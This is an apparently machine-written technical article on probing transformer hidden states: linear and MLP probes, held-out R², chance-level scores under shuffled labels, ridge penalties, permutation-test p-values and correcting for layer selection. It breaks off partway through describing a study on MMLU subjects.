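# Permutation baselines and nonlinear probes: telling absent from nonlinearly encoded information in transformer hidden states

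## Hidden states, probes and R²

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal activity carries. A researcher records the vectors that a trained network computes while it processes some inputs, then trains a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict a quantity from those vectors alone. If a probe can predict a city's latitude from the vector that a language model computes for the city's name, the vector carries information about latitude. A probe that fails is harder to interpret, because the quantity may be missing from the vectors or may be there in a form that this kind of probe cannot recover. Two quick tests help to tell these cases apart. One refits the probe on shuffled labels to find the score that chance alone produces, and the other fits a small nonlinear probe to the same vectors.

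The method goes back about a decade. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers to predict grammatical properties such as part of speech and tense from word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word). Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, recovered facts about countries and cities from word embeddings. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to successive layers of image-recognition networks. They called these classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

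### From text to a table of vectors

A transformer, the architecture behind current large language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds one vector for each token position. This vector is the hidden state, often also called the residual-stream activation. A 12-token sentence in a 32-layer model yields 12 × 32 = 384 hidden states, all of the same length. That length varies by model. It is 768 coordinates in the worked example of Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, which is interpretability course material, and between 4,096 and 8,192 in the Llama-2 language models that *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) probed.

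Gurnee and Tegmark, for example, assembled 39,585 names of places around the world, ran each name through the language model, and saved the hidden state at the name's last token for each layer. For one layer, this gives a table with one row per place and one column per coordinate of the hidden state. They labeled each row with the place's true latitude and longitude. Fitting the probe changes only the probe's weights, and the language model stays frozen. If the model were trained too, the score would partly measure what it could learn about geography during the experiment, rather than only what its hidden states already contained.

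Before fitting the probe, the researcher splits the rows. Bau Lab gives 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing as a standard division. The probe learns its weights on the training rows, the validation rows are used to choose settings such as penalty strength, and the test rows produce the reported score. Rows that share something the probe could memorise have to stay in the same part of the split. Gupta and colleagues, for example, divided their data by country, so every test country was new to the probe. Any averages used to rescale the coordinates should also come from the training rows alone, because otherwise the test rows influence the fit.

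A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates has 4,096 weights to adjust. With 2,000 training examples, it can usually match every training label exactly, even if the labels are made up, so its score on those examples is not evidence that the hidden states encode the information.

### The two probes

A linear probe predicts the target as a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates plus a constant:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

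Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ a vector of weights of the same length, and $b$ a single number. For numerical targets researchers usually fit it by ridge regression, which looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum is the squared error on the training examples. The added term, the ridge penalty, makes large weights costly. With λ = 0 the method is ordinary least squares; as λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the predictions towards the average training label. Once the researcher has subtracted the training means from the hidden states and the labels, the solution has a closed form,

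$$w = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top y$$

where $H$ is the table of training hidden states, $y$ the column of labels and $I$ the identity matrix. Two people who fit the same data with the same λ therefore get the same probe, and any λ above zero guarantees a unique solution even when the coordinates outnumber the examples.

The choice of λ matters a good deal in that situation, and it has to be made using the training data. Gurnee and Tegmark used leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each candidate λ by predicting every training example from a fit on all the others. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses the same method with twenty candidates between 0.01 and 1,000, and extends the range to 100,000 for transformer activations. If the range stops too low, the probe can overfit and score poorly for that reason alone.

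The MLP probe (for multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) puts a nonlinear step between the hidden state and the prediction:

$$\hat{y} = w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ forms several weighted sums of the coordinates, ReLU replaces every negative result with zero, and $w_2$ combines what remains. Without the ReLU, the two steps would reduce to one weighted sum, and the probe would be linear. Gurnee and Tegmark used 256 of these sums. On a hidden state of 4,096 coordinates, such a probe with one output has 1,049,089 parameters, against 4,097 for the linear probe. It has no closed-form solution, so its score also depends on the random starting weights, the learning rate and when training stops.

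A probe with more capacity does not always score better on unseen examples. For the smallest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probe reached an R² of 0.881 on world places, and their MLP probe reached 0.897. On the publication dates of news headlines, the linear probe scored higher, with 0.564 against 0.467 for the MLP. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded from all their comparisons that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them.

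### What R² measures

R² compares the probe's errors with the errors of a very dull competitor, which ignores the hidden states and predicts the mean label every time:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{SSE}}{\mathrm{SST}}, \qquad \mathrm{SSE} = \sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{SST} = \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2$$

SSE is the probe's squared error, and SST is the squared error of always predicting the mean $\bar{y}$. R² is 1 when the probe's predictions are perfect and 0 when SSE equals SST.

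On the training examples, the R² of a least-squares fit with an intercept cannot fall below 0, because setting every weight to zero and predicting the mean already gives 0. On unseen examples, R² can range from minus infinity to 1. *The out-of-sample $R^2$* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) gives this range and treats R² as a comparison between the model's predictions and the mean, with a negative value meaning that the mean predicted better. Held-out R² is the relevant measure in probing, so from here on R² without qualification means the held-out value.

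Under the definition that Hawinkel and colleagues give, held-out R² also depends on the number of training examples, because a probe with little data estimates its weights badly. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) re-examines a personality data set with 1,821 predictors. The predictors account for an estimated 22% of the variance in people's sociability, but a ridge regression on the available sample reaches a held-out R² of only 0.088. These figures can both be right, because 22% is an estimate of how much signal the predictors hold, while 0.088 reflects how much of it this regression could extract from this many people.

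Some papers use R² to mean the squared correlation between predictions and labels, which can be very different from 1 − SSE/SST. Suppose five test examples have true values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and a probe predicts 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. Every prediction is 20 too high, so the squared correlation is 1. But SSE is 2,000 and SST is 1,000, which makes R² −1. If the probe instead predicted the true values in reverse order, the squared correlation would still be 1, but R² would be −3.

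The same thing happens in milder form with real data. Staerk, Klinkhammer and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of polygenic prediction models*, compared three methods that predict body mass index from genes. By 1 − SSE/SST, the best method scored 0.048 and the runner-up 0.036; by squared correlation, they scored 0.055 and 0.099, so the order flipped. Squared correlation is a particular problem for near-zero results because it can never be negative, so a probe that does worse than the mean still gets a small positive score. Staerk and colleagues also distinguish two versions of 1 − SSE/SST, one with the mean of the training labels in the denominator and one with the mean of the test labels. These are nearly equal after a random split of a large data set, but careful researchers state which one they use.

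Categorical targets need other scores. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can serve the same purpose as R² when compared with a baseline. The natural baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent class, which Köhn described as the accuracy a classifier would reach without any information. For yes-or-no attributes of cities, such as whether a city lies in a given county, Gupta and colleagues found that this guess was right 97% of the time, so their probe's 99% was an improvement of only about two percentage points. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe gives a randomly drawn positive example a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. Guessing therefore yields 0.5 regardless of class frequencies. Like squared correlation, AUROC can be high when the predictions are correctly ordered but their values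 are wrong.

### Decodable and used

A good score shows that a probe can predict a quantity, but not that the model uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this problem with their own map. If a model only had a separate direction for each country, a linear probe could still score well by weighting each direction by that country's latitude, and the map's geometry would come from the labels. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's review of the method, describes experiments in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the task the network was trained on. A model may also rely on information that a given probe cannot decode. To find out whether a model uses a quantity, researchers have to intervene on the hidden states and check whether the output changes, since shuffled labels and MLP probes only help determine what is decodable.

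### A held-out R² of 0.02

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's hidden states contain information about the elevation of towns. She collects 2,000 town names, takes the hidden states from a middle layer, fits a ridge probe, and gets a held-out R² of 0.02. If the elevations have a standard deviation of 500 metres, always predicting the mean gives a root-mean-square error of 500 metres, and the probe reduces this to about 495 metres.

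The result does not establish that the model fails to represent elevation. It has at least three possible explanations, which call for different next steps. Belinkov quotes several papers that infer from low probe scores that information is absent, though one immediately softens the claim to "not encoded in a useful way".

The hidden states may carry a *weak signal* that a linear probe can read. They may contain little information about elevation, or 2,000 towns may be too few for the probe to extract more, as in the sociability data. The target may also be hard to predict from the input, in which case a low R² can be close to the highest attainable. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to pool the results of several studies, which requires inferring how much the true effects vary between studies. On data with more sampling noise, the probe's R² for that variation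 fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The R² of the best possible prediction from the full input also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40, so the probe still recovered about 85% of the attainable score.

Alternatively, the hidden states may carry elevation in *nonlinear form*, so that no weighted sum of coordinates recovers much of it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a model of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with 62–75% accuracy. Relabelling the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, raised accuracy to 99%. The hidden states already contained the colour information, since whose piece it is and whose turn it is together determine the colour, but that combination is not a weighted sum.

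Finally, there may be *no signal*. A plausible example in Gupta and colleagues' work is each country's numeric ISO code. Ordinary text about a country doesn't reflect that number, and their regression ranked countries by it slightly worse than the baseline of predicting the mean.

Shuffling the labels tests whether an R² of 0.02 is a signal at all. The researcher refits the same probe many times on randomly ordered labels and counts how often R² reaches 0.02. If it almost never does, the hidden states carry a weak linear signal, though they may also encode a larger part of the information nonlinearly. If it often does, the linear probe has detected nothing, and the information could be either absent or encoded nonlinearly. An MLP probe can help distinguish these two cases, provided that the researcher compares it with its own shuffled-label baseline, because a probe with a million weights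 may have a different chance level from one with four thousand. If the MLP probe also detects nothing, absence becomes more credible, but only to the extent that these probes, with this much data, would have detected a signal of the size she cares about.

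## Why chance-level R² is not zero

Always predicting the mean gives an R² of 0, but a probe trained on meaningless labels instead fits accidental patterns in the training examples. This raises its score on those examples and lowers it on unseen ones. The chance level, meaning the typical score of the same probe on shuffled labels, can therefore be well above or below zero. For least squares, it depends mainly on the number of coordinates, p, and the number of training examples, n.

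### On the training examples

In an example with three towns, each town's hidden state is a single number, and the three values are 1, 2 and 3. One town, chosen at random, has the label 1, and the other two have the label 0. If the first or last town has the label 1, the best straight line has a training R² of 0.75. If the middle town has it, the line is flat and R² is 0. The average over the three arrangements is 0.5, even though the labels are assigned without regard to the hidden states.

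The general result is that the average training R² over all orderings of the labels is exactly p/(n − 1). To derive it, subtract the training means from the labels $y$ and from each coordinate, and let $H$ be the centred table of hidden states. Suppose $H$ has rank p, so that no column is a weighted sum of the others. The least-squares predictions are then $Py$, with

$$P = H(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top$$

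The matrix $P$ is a projection: it replaces $y$ with the closest vector that a weighted sum of the columns can produce. The errors $y - Py$ are perpendicular to the predictions, which gives

$$R^2_{\text{train}} = \frac{y^\top P y}{y^\top y} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(P\,yy^\top)}{\mathrm{SST}}$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Shuffling changes $yy^\top$ but not SST. Averaged over all orderings, each diagonal entry of $yy^\top$ is SST/n. Because the centred labels sum to zero, each off-diagonal entry averages −SST/(n(n − 1)). Together these give

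$$\mathbb{E}[yy^\top] = \frac{\mathrm{SST}}{n-1}\left(I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right)$$

with $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones. Multiplying by $P$ removes the second term, since every column of $H$ sums to zero. The trace of a projection matrix equals its rank, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2_{\text{train}}] = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(P)}{n-1} = \frac{p}{n-1}$$

When the labels are shuffled, a linear probe fitted by least squares has an average training R² of p/(n − 1), where p is the number of hidden-state coordinates and n is the number of training examples. This holds for any hidden states and any labels that are not all equal, as long as the probe has an intercept and no penalty. If some coordinates are redundant, p is instead the rank of the centered hidden-state matrix. With 768 coordinates and 2,000 training examples, the average is 768/1,999, or 0.38. When p reaches n − 1, the probe fits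 every shuffle perfectly and the average is 1.

The same inflation occurs in ecology. Manage, Accorsi and colleagues (2026), in *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA*, studied PERMANOVA, which measures how much group membership explains differences between samples. Five groups are equivalent to four features, so the expected R² under no group differences is 4/(n − 1), which is 0.21 for 20 samples and 0.04 for 100. Across 1,000 simulated data sets at each sample size, the scores closely followed the theoretical distribution. For a single normally distributed label, that distribution is a Beta with parameters p/2 and (n − 1 − p)/2. In the 768-coordinate example its standard deviation is only 0.015, so almost every shuffle would give a training R² near 0.38.

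Adjusted R², which Hawinkel and colleagues credit to Wherry (1931), corrects for this:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R^2_{\text{train}})\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

Adjusted R² is exactly 0 when the training R² equals its chance average, p/(n − 1). In the same example, it lowers a training R² of 0.50 to 0.19. The correction requires p to be below n − 1, and it does not carry over to ridge regression, where p overstates how freely the probe can fit. It estimates the population R², which the best possible linear probe would reach with unlimited training data, rather than the score on new data.

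### On unseen examples

If the labels have nothing to do with the hidden states, the best weights are all zero. The fitted weights scatter around zero instead and add noise to predictions on new examples, so the expected held-out R² is negative.

How negative depends on the covariance of the fitted weights, which is $\sigma^2(H^\top H)^{-1}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the labels. For normally distributed hidden states with covariance $\Sigma$, the average of $(H^\top H)^{-1}$ is $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-p-2)$. Each of the p coordinates then adds the same amount of noise, and the ratio of the probe's expected squared error to that of the training mean is

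$$1 + \frac{p}{n-p-2} = \frac{n-2}{n-p-2}$$

With p = 768 and n = 2,000, the ratio is 1,998/1,230, or 1.62, so the chance level is about −0.62. Here n is the number of training rows, so if the researcher has 2,000 towns and trains on 80% of them, n is 1,600 and the chance level drops to −0.93.

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proves the version without an intercept, which has n − 1 and n − p − 1 in the fraction. Fitting an intercept lowers the effective number of examples by one. The labels need not be normally distributed, but the formula assumes that they have constant variance, that p is below n − 2 and that the examples are independent, which tokens from one text usually are not.

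*From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) shows that the result is the same for normal features whatever their covariance, so correlations between hidden-state coordinates do not change it. In the paper's simulations with 100 examples and 50 non-normal features, the theory was still very accurate when the features had a bounded range, but heavy-tailed features produced quite a bit more error than it predicts. A hidden state with occasional extreme values could therefore have a chance level below −0.62. The paper's proof also gives a bound for features of any distribution: the added error is at least $\sigma^2$ times the number of fitted coefficients divided by n. In the running example, this puts the chance level at −0.38 or lower.

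### When zero is good news

The same calculation works when the hidden states do carry a linear signal. Let ρ² be the population R², and assume that the rest of the label's variation is independent of the hidden state. Then

$$R^2 \approx 1 - (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{n-2}{n-p-2}$$

Held-out R² is zero when ρ² = p/(n − 2), which is 768/1,998, or 0.38, in the running example. At that point, the signal raises R² by as much as the badly estimated weights lower it. A researcher who sees a held-out R² of 0 may conclude that the probe found nothing, even though the hidden states linearly encode 38% of the label's variance. At ρ² = 0.2, held-out R² would be about −0.30, which is bad for prediction but well above the chance level of −0.62.

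Hawinkel and colleagues provide a standard error for held-out R² and use it to test whether a model predicts better than the mean. This test is useful to someone who wants to use the predictions, but it can miss a large signal in the hidden states because it compares R² with 0 rather than with its chance level.

### What a ridge penalty does

Most linear probes have a penalty, which moves the chance level towards zero. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight in a direction by d²/(d² + λ), where d² is the sum of squares of the centred training hidden states in that direction and λ is the penalty strength. If λ equals d², the weight halves and the noise it adds to the squared error falls to a quarter. Weights shrink the most in directions with little variance.

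Rosset and Tibshirani prove that as λ grows, this noise never increases and approaches zero. With unrelated labels, only this noise makes the probe's predictions differ from the training mean, so the expected score rises towards 0.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for coordinates that are independent and have unit variance. With γ = p/n, random-matrix theory gives the large-sample approximation

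$$R^2_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{4\gamma}{(1+\gamma+\lambda/n)^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

For 2,000 training examples the chance levels are:

| Penalty λ | p = 768 | p = 2,000 | p = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.62 | no finite mean | −0.95 |
| 200 | −0.41 | −1.14 | −0.70 |
| 2,000 | −0.09 | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| 20,000 | −0.003 | −0.007 | −0.012 |

Real hidden states have correlated coordinates of unequal variance, so their chance-level R² at a given λ will differ from the table's values. The table still shows how much the range of candidate penalties matters. In the last column's setting, a search that stopped at λ = 1,000 would leave the chance level at about −0.35.

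Cross-validation usually picks a large ridge penalty λ when there is no signal, because predictions close to the mean have the smallest error. A well-tuned ridge probe therefore tends to have a chance level slightly below zero. An R² of 0 is much closer to chance for such a probe than for a least-squares probe.

### Near and beyond p = n

Without a penalty, the chance level falls sharply as p approaches n. With 2,000 examples, it is about −19 at 1,900 coordinates and about −249 at 1,990. Near p = n, the probe has just enough coordinates to fit every label, and doing so often takes enormous weights. Belkin and colleagues prove that the expected error is infinite when p is within one of n (with an intercept, from n − 2 to n). Any single fit still gives a finite score, but occasional huge errors keep the average over repeated fits from converging.

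Once the number of coordinates p exceeds the number of training examples n, many sets of weights fit the training labels exactly. The usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. Extra coordinates then let the probe spread the fit over more and smaller weights, so the error on new examples falls again. For independent normal coordinates of equal variance and a probe with an intercept, the chance level is −(n − 1)/(p − n), or −0.95 for 4,096 coordinates and 2,000 examples. This is much closer to zero than −249, but the training R² is 1 in the real fit and in every shuffled fit, so only held-out scores can distinguish them.

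Reducing the dimensionality of the hidden states before fitting the probe avoids the problem. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the hidden states vary most, without using the labels. With 50 components, the average training R² under shuffling is exactly 50/1,999, or about 0.025, and the held-out chance level is roughly −0.03. However, the probe cannot detect a signal in the discarded directions.

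### Squared correlation

Squared correlation cannot go below zero, so its chance level differs from that of 1 − SSE/SST. The squared correlation between m test labels and one column of predictions equals the training R² of a line fitted with one feature, so the training formula gives an average of 1/(m − 1) over random orderings of the labels. With 200 test examples, that is 0.005, whatever p and n are. The least-squares probe with a chance level of −0.62 by 1 − SSE/SST has a chance level of +0.005 by squared correlation on the same predictions.

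Other scores that cannot be negative need the same care. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between the features people relied on to tell human from AI-written text and the features that actually distinguish the two. On one task, the overlap was 0.572 (confidence interval 0.298 to 0.791). Although the interval is well above zero, the result was not significant (p = 0.320), because two unrelated sets of feature weights also overlap to some degree.

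### Small test sets

The formulas give averages, and a single score can land some way from them. Suppose a heavily penalised probe makes predictions whose variance is a fraction v of the labels' variance. If the labels are unrelated and v is small, its R² on m test examples averages about −v, with a standard deviation of about

$$2\sqrt{v/m}$$

For v = 0.01 and 200 test towns, R² across shuffles has an average of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.014. An R² of 0.02 is about two standard deviations above that average, and roughly one shuffle in sixty would reach it. With 50 test towns, the standard deviation is 0.028, and about one shuffle in seven would reach 0.02.

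The choice of baseline also matters more when the test set is small. If SST uses the mean of the test labels, a constant prediction of the training mean scores below zero on average, because the test mean fits the test labels better. This lowers R² by about 0.005 with 200 test examples and 0.05 with 20.

### Probes that have no formula

The derivations above assume that the predictions are a matrix times the labels, where the matrix depends only on the hidden states. This holds for least squares and for ridge with a fixed λ. Choosing λ by cross-validation violates the assumption because the choice depends on the labels. An MLP probe violates it more extensively, since training shapes its hidden units around the labels.

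An MLP probe's chance-level R² can't be calculated from its parameter count. A probe with 256 hidden units on 768 coordinates has 197,121 parameters, and using that count as p in p/(n − 1) would give a training R² of about 99, although R² cannot exceed 1. *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) notes that neural networks can often fit labels replaced by pure noise. After a probe is trained on shuffled labels, its R² on new examples depends on how it was trained. The R² is about −1 if the probe memorises the shuffled labels and its predictions vary as much as the labels do, and near 0 if early stopping ends training while its predictions are still close to the mean.

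Even a tiny neural network can fit shuffled labels better than the true ones. In *Testing for no effect in regression problems*, Ciszewski, Söhl and colleagues (2023) generated labels as the sum of two squared features plus a little noise, then fitted such a network to samples of 10 examples. In five of ten samples, at least one of 200 shuffled versions of the labels gave a higher R² than the true labels. R² was computed on the training data because the method does not split the sample.

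Selecting a layer by its test score raises the chance level further. Suppose the researcher fits the penalised probe from the test-set example to 32 layers and reports the best test score. If the layers' scores were independent, the best of 32 would average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. With 200 test towns, that is an increase of 0.019, so selection alone would produce almost all of the R² of 0.02. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, but no general formula gives its size. Choosing the layer on validation rows and scoring it once on the test rows avoids this inflation.

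*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows the effect in real models. Its probes predicted whether language models' answers to medical questions were correct. With shuffled labels, AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to the chance level of 0.5, but the best layer's AUROC averaged about 0.56 across the 16 combinations of model and writing style and reached 0.622 in one of them. The probes with real labels scored between 0.71 and 0.77, so the paper's conclusion still holds, but a best-layer score of 0.60 would have been weak evidence.

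For these probes, the researcher has to simulate the chance level by refitting on shuffled labels. That level may well be near zero. In *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026), regressions on shuffled answers gave R² values close to 0, even when averaging only the three highest values across layers and components, compared with values close to 1 for the correct answers.

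The probe for shuffled labels has to be fitted the same way as the real one. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) refits its linear probe on shuffled labels with the same number of PCA components and the same ridge penalty as in the main experiment. Ciszewski and colleagues also keep tuning parameters fixed across shuffles. This is adequate if the researcher chose the parameters without looking at the labels. If she chose them because they gave the best score on the real labels, the shuffled fits need their own search too. Otherwise, the comparison leaves out the advantage that the search gave the real probe.

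## The shuffled-label permutation test

For most probes, the chance level has to be estimated by simulation, usually by shuffling the labels. A researcher who has probed 2,000 towns for elevation keeps the hidden states fixed and randomly reassigns the 2,000 elevations, so a mountain village may get the elevation of a port. This removes the link between each town and its own elevation but leaves the hidden states, the spread of the elevations and any outliers unchanged. Any score the probe now reaches is therefore due to chance.

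The null hypothesis is that the labels are independent of the hidden states. If this is true and the labels are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, then the true order of the elevations is one random order among many, and the real score should have the same distribution as the shuffled scores. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) trace this idea to Fisher, who in 1935 assumed that the statistician would go through every possible order, and to Dwass, who in 1957 examined the use of a random subset. With 2,000 labels, there are too many orders to go through, so the test has to use a random subset.

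Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe label shuffling as a test of whether a classifier has found real class structure in the data. Their second test keeps the labels and shuffles each feature separately within each class, to check whether the classifier uses dependencies between features. Suppose one coordinate holds a signal plus noise and another holds only the same noise. A probe can subtract the second from the first to recover the signal. Shuffling within classes breaks the match between the two coordinates, so the probe's score drops.

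### The procedure

1. Run the whole probing procedure on the real labels and record the score, for example held-out R².
2. Put the labels in a random order and leave the hidden states alone.
3. Rerun the whole procedure on the shuffled labels, with the same split into training, validation and test rows: rescaling, PCA, the search for λ, the fit and the scoring.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are m shuffled scores, with a new random order each time.
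5. Count how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one. Call this number b and compute p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

Each shuffle requires rerunning every step that uses the labels. Rescaling and PCA on the training rows don't use them, so the researcher can compute them once. Ridge regression with a fixed λ needs little extra computation per shuffle, because the matrix $(H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1}H^\top$ doesn't depend on the labels either. Multiplying it by 1,000 columns of labels, one real and 999 shuffled, gives all the weights at once.

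A step that uses the labels has to be repeated for every shuffle. Suppose the researcher picks the 50 coordinates, out of 4,096, that correlate best with elevation across all 2,000 towns, and only then splits the data, so the selection uses the test rows. Even with random labels and independent coordinates, a probe on 50 coordinates chosen this way would get a held-out R² above 0.1. If she shuffles only after the selection, the shuffled scores are close to zero and the real score looks significant. If she repeats the selection for every shuffle, the shuffled scores are inflated by the same amount as the real one, which reveals the mistake.

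### Why the probe has to be refitted

It would be quicker to train the probe once and shuffle only the test labels. This is a legitimate test, but of something narrower. With the predictions fixed, the squared error under a shuffle π is

$$\mathrm{SSE}_\pi = \mathrm{SST} + \sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{y})^2 - 2\sum_i (y_{\pi(i)} - \bar{y})(\hat{y}_i - \bar{y})$$

Only the last term changes between shuffles, and it averages zero. The test therefore checks whether this one probe's predictions correlate with the labels of unseen examples. If the test rows were not used for training or selection, a small p-value is good evidence of such a correlation.

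However, this shortcut does not give the chance level of the probing procedure, meaning how well this kind of probe does when there is nothing to learn. The average shuffled score is minus the ratio of the middle term to SST, so it depends on how far the trained probe's predictions spread. For example, suppose a well-tuned ridge probe has an R² of 0.5 and its predictions have half the variance of the labels. Shuffling the test labels gives an average R² of −0.5, because the predictions vary as much as before but are now scored against the wrong towns' labels. Refitting the same procedure on shuffled labels does give the chance level, which is slightly below 0 on average, as usual for a well-tuned ridge probe.

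Refitting also tests a broader claim. A fixed probe may fail because its training went badly, but refitting compares what the training procedure can learn from the real labels with what it can learn from shuffled ones.

Under cross-validation, each fold has its own probe, and the shortcut of shuffling labels without refitting can give the wrong baseline. In an extreme case, a probe ignores the hidden states and predicts the mean of its training labels, and it is scored by leaving out one example at a time. Leaving out a high label lowers the mean of the others, so the predictions have a correlation of exactly −1 with the labels. Shuffling the labels after the predictions are made gives correlations around 0, which makes the real result look like a strong negative relationship. Refitting after each shuffle gives the correct baseline, which is −1 every time.

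### The p-value

Under the null hypothesis, the real score and the m shuffled scores are m + 1 draws from the same process. If there are no ties, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 scores. The chance that b or fewer shuffled scores exceed it is therefore (b + 1)/(m + 1).

Phipson and Smyth reach the same result by another route. Let u be the share of all possible shuffles that would score at least as high as the real labels. Under the null hypothesis u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for a given u the count b is binomial. Averaging over u gives

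$$P(B = b) = \int_0^1 \binom{m}{b}u^b(1-u)^{m-b}\,du = \frac{1}{m+1}$$

for every b from 0 to m, so all counts are equally likely.

The more obvious formula, b/m, is an unbiased estimate of u, but using it as a p-value produces too many false positives. Phipson and Smyth show that a test at level α then rejects a true null hypothesis with probability (⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1), where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. With α = 0.05, this probability is 2/21, or 9.5%, for 20 shuffles and 5.9% for 100.

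The b/m formula can also give a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple testing can fix. In Phipson and Smyth's genomics example, with 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none of them had any effect. Probing hundreds of attributes at every layer of several models carries a similar risk.

With m shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), which is 0.05 for 19 shuffles, 0.01 for 99 and 0.001 for 999. In the elevation example with 200 test towns, about one shuffle in sixty reached the real R² of 0.02. With 999 shuffles, the researcher would count 16 or 17 of these and get a p-value near 0.018. With 99, the p-value would usually land between 0.01 and 0.05. With 19, there is a 73% chance that no shuffle reaches 0.02. The p-value is then 0.05, whether the true tail probability is one in sixty or one in a million.

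If the random orders can repeat, (b + 1)/(m + 1) is slightly too large, because some shuffles may reproduce the real labels. This error makes the test conservative and is negligible with 2,000 distinct elevations. It can matter when only a few hundred distinct arrangements exist, but the researcher can then test all of them instead of sampling.

A single shuffled run is a useful sanity check. If the probe still scores well, there is probably a bug or a leak between the training and test rows. But one run is not enough for a significance test. Under the null hypothesis, the real labels beat a single shuffle half the time, so with m = 1 the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. One run also doesn't show how much shuffled scores vary, so it can't establish whether an R² of 0.02 is far from a shuffled −0.01.

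### Choosing among layers

If a researcher fits a probe at each of 32 layers and reports the best one, the shuffled runs have to include the same selection step. For each shuffle, she uses the same shuffled labels at all 32 layers, fits all 32 probes and keeps only the highest score. She then compares the best real score with the highest scores from the shuffles.

In the elevation example, suppose the R² of 0.02 came from the best of 32 layers, and each layer alone has a one-in-sixty chance of reaching it with shuffled labels. If all the layers had identical hidden states, the maximum would reach 0.02 in one shuffle in sixty. If their scores were independent, it would do so in 42% of shuffles. The rate for real layers lies somewhere between. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers' shuffled scores. Shuffling separately for each layer would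 destroy that similarity, making the maxima too high and the test too strict.

The researcher can judge every layer against the same list of maxima, counting a layer as significant if its real score exceeds the list's 95th percentile. If no layer carries the information, the chance of one or more false positives is about 5%. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would need p-values below 0.0016 and so at least 639 shuffles. The test based on maxima can reach p = 0.05 with 19 shuffles, although more shuffles give a more stable result. If some layers have noisier shuffled scores than others, they will supply most of the maxima. The researcher can avoid this by first expressing each score in standard deviations above its layer's shuffled mean.

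*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* reports a shuffled-label AUROC of 0.488, averaged over all layers. Its main results for real labels are best-layer scores, with the layer chosen on the same 200 test statements used to compute the score, so they should be compared with best-layer scores on shuffled labels. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect statements, an uninformative probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.04 if the statements are independent. Picking the best of a dozen or more layers can then easily add 0.05.

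For questions in textbook style, the real best-layer AUROC averaged 0.775 across the four models, which is too high for selection to plausibly explain. For questions rewritten as clinical notes, it averaged 0.631 on facts held out of training. Selection alone could produce about 0.55, so there is probably some signal, but the margin is much smaller than the gap between 0.631 and 0.488. Computing a set of shuffled maxima for each model on clinical notes would show how much of the score is due to selection.

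In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) included the selection in their test. They took 16 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and labelled eight as knowledge-oriented (e.g. anatomy and prehistory) and eight as reasoning-oriented (e.g. formal logic). The probe had to predict the labels of questions from subjects that were not in its training data. All questions in a subject share a label, so they shuffled the labels across subjects rather than across questions.

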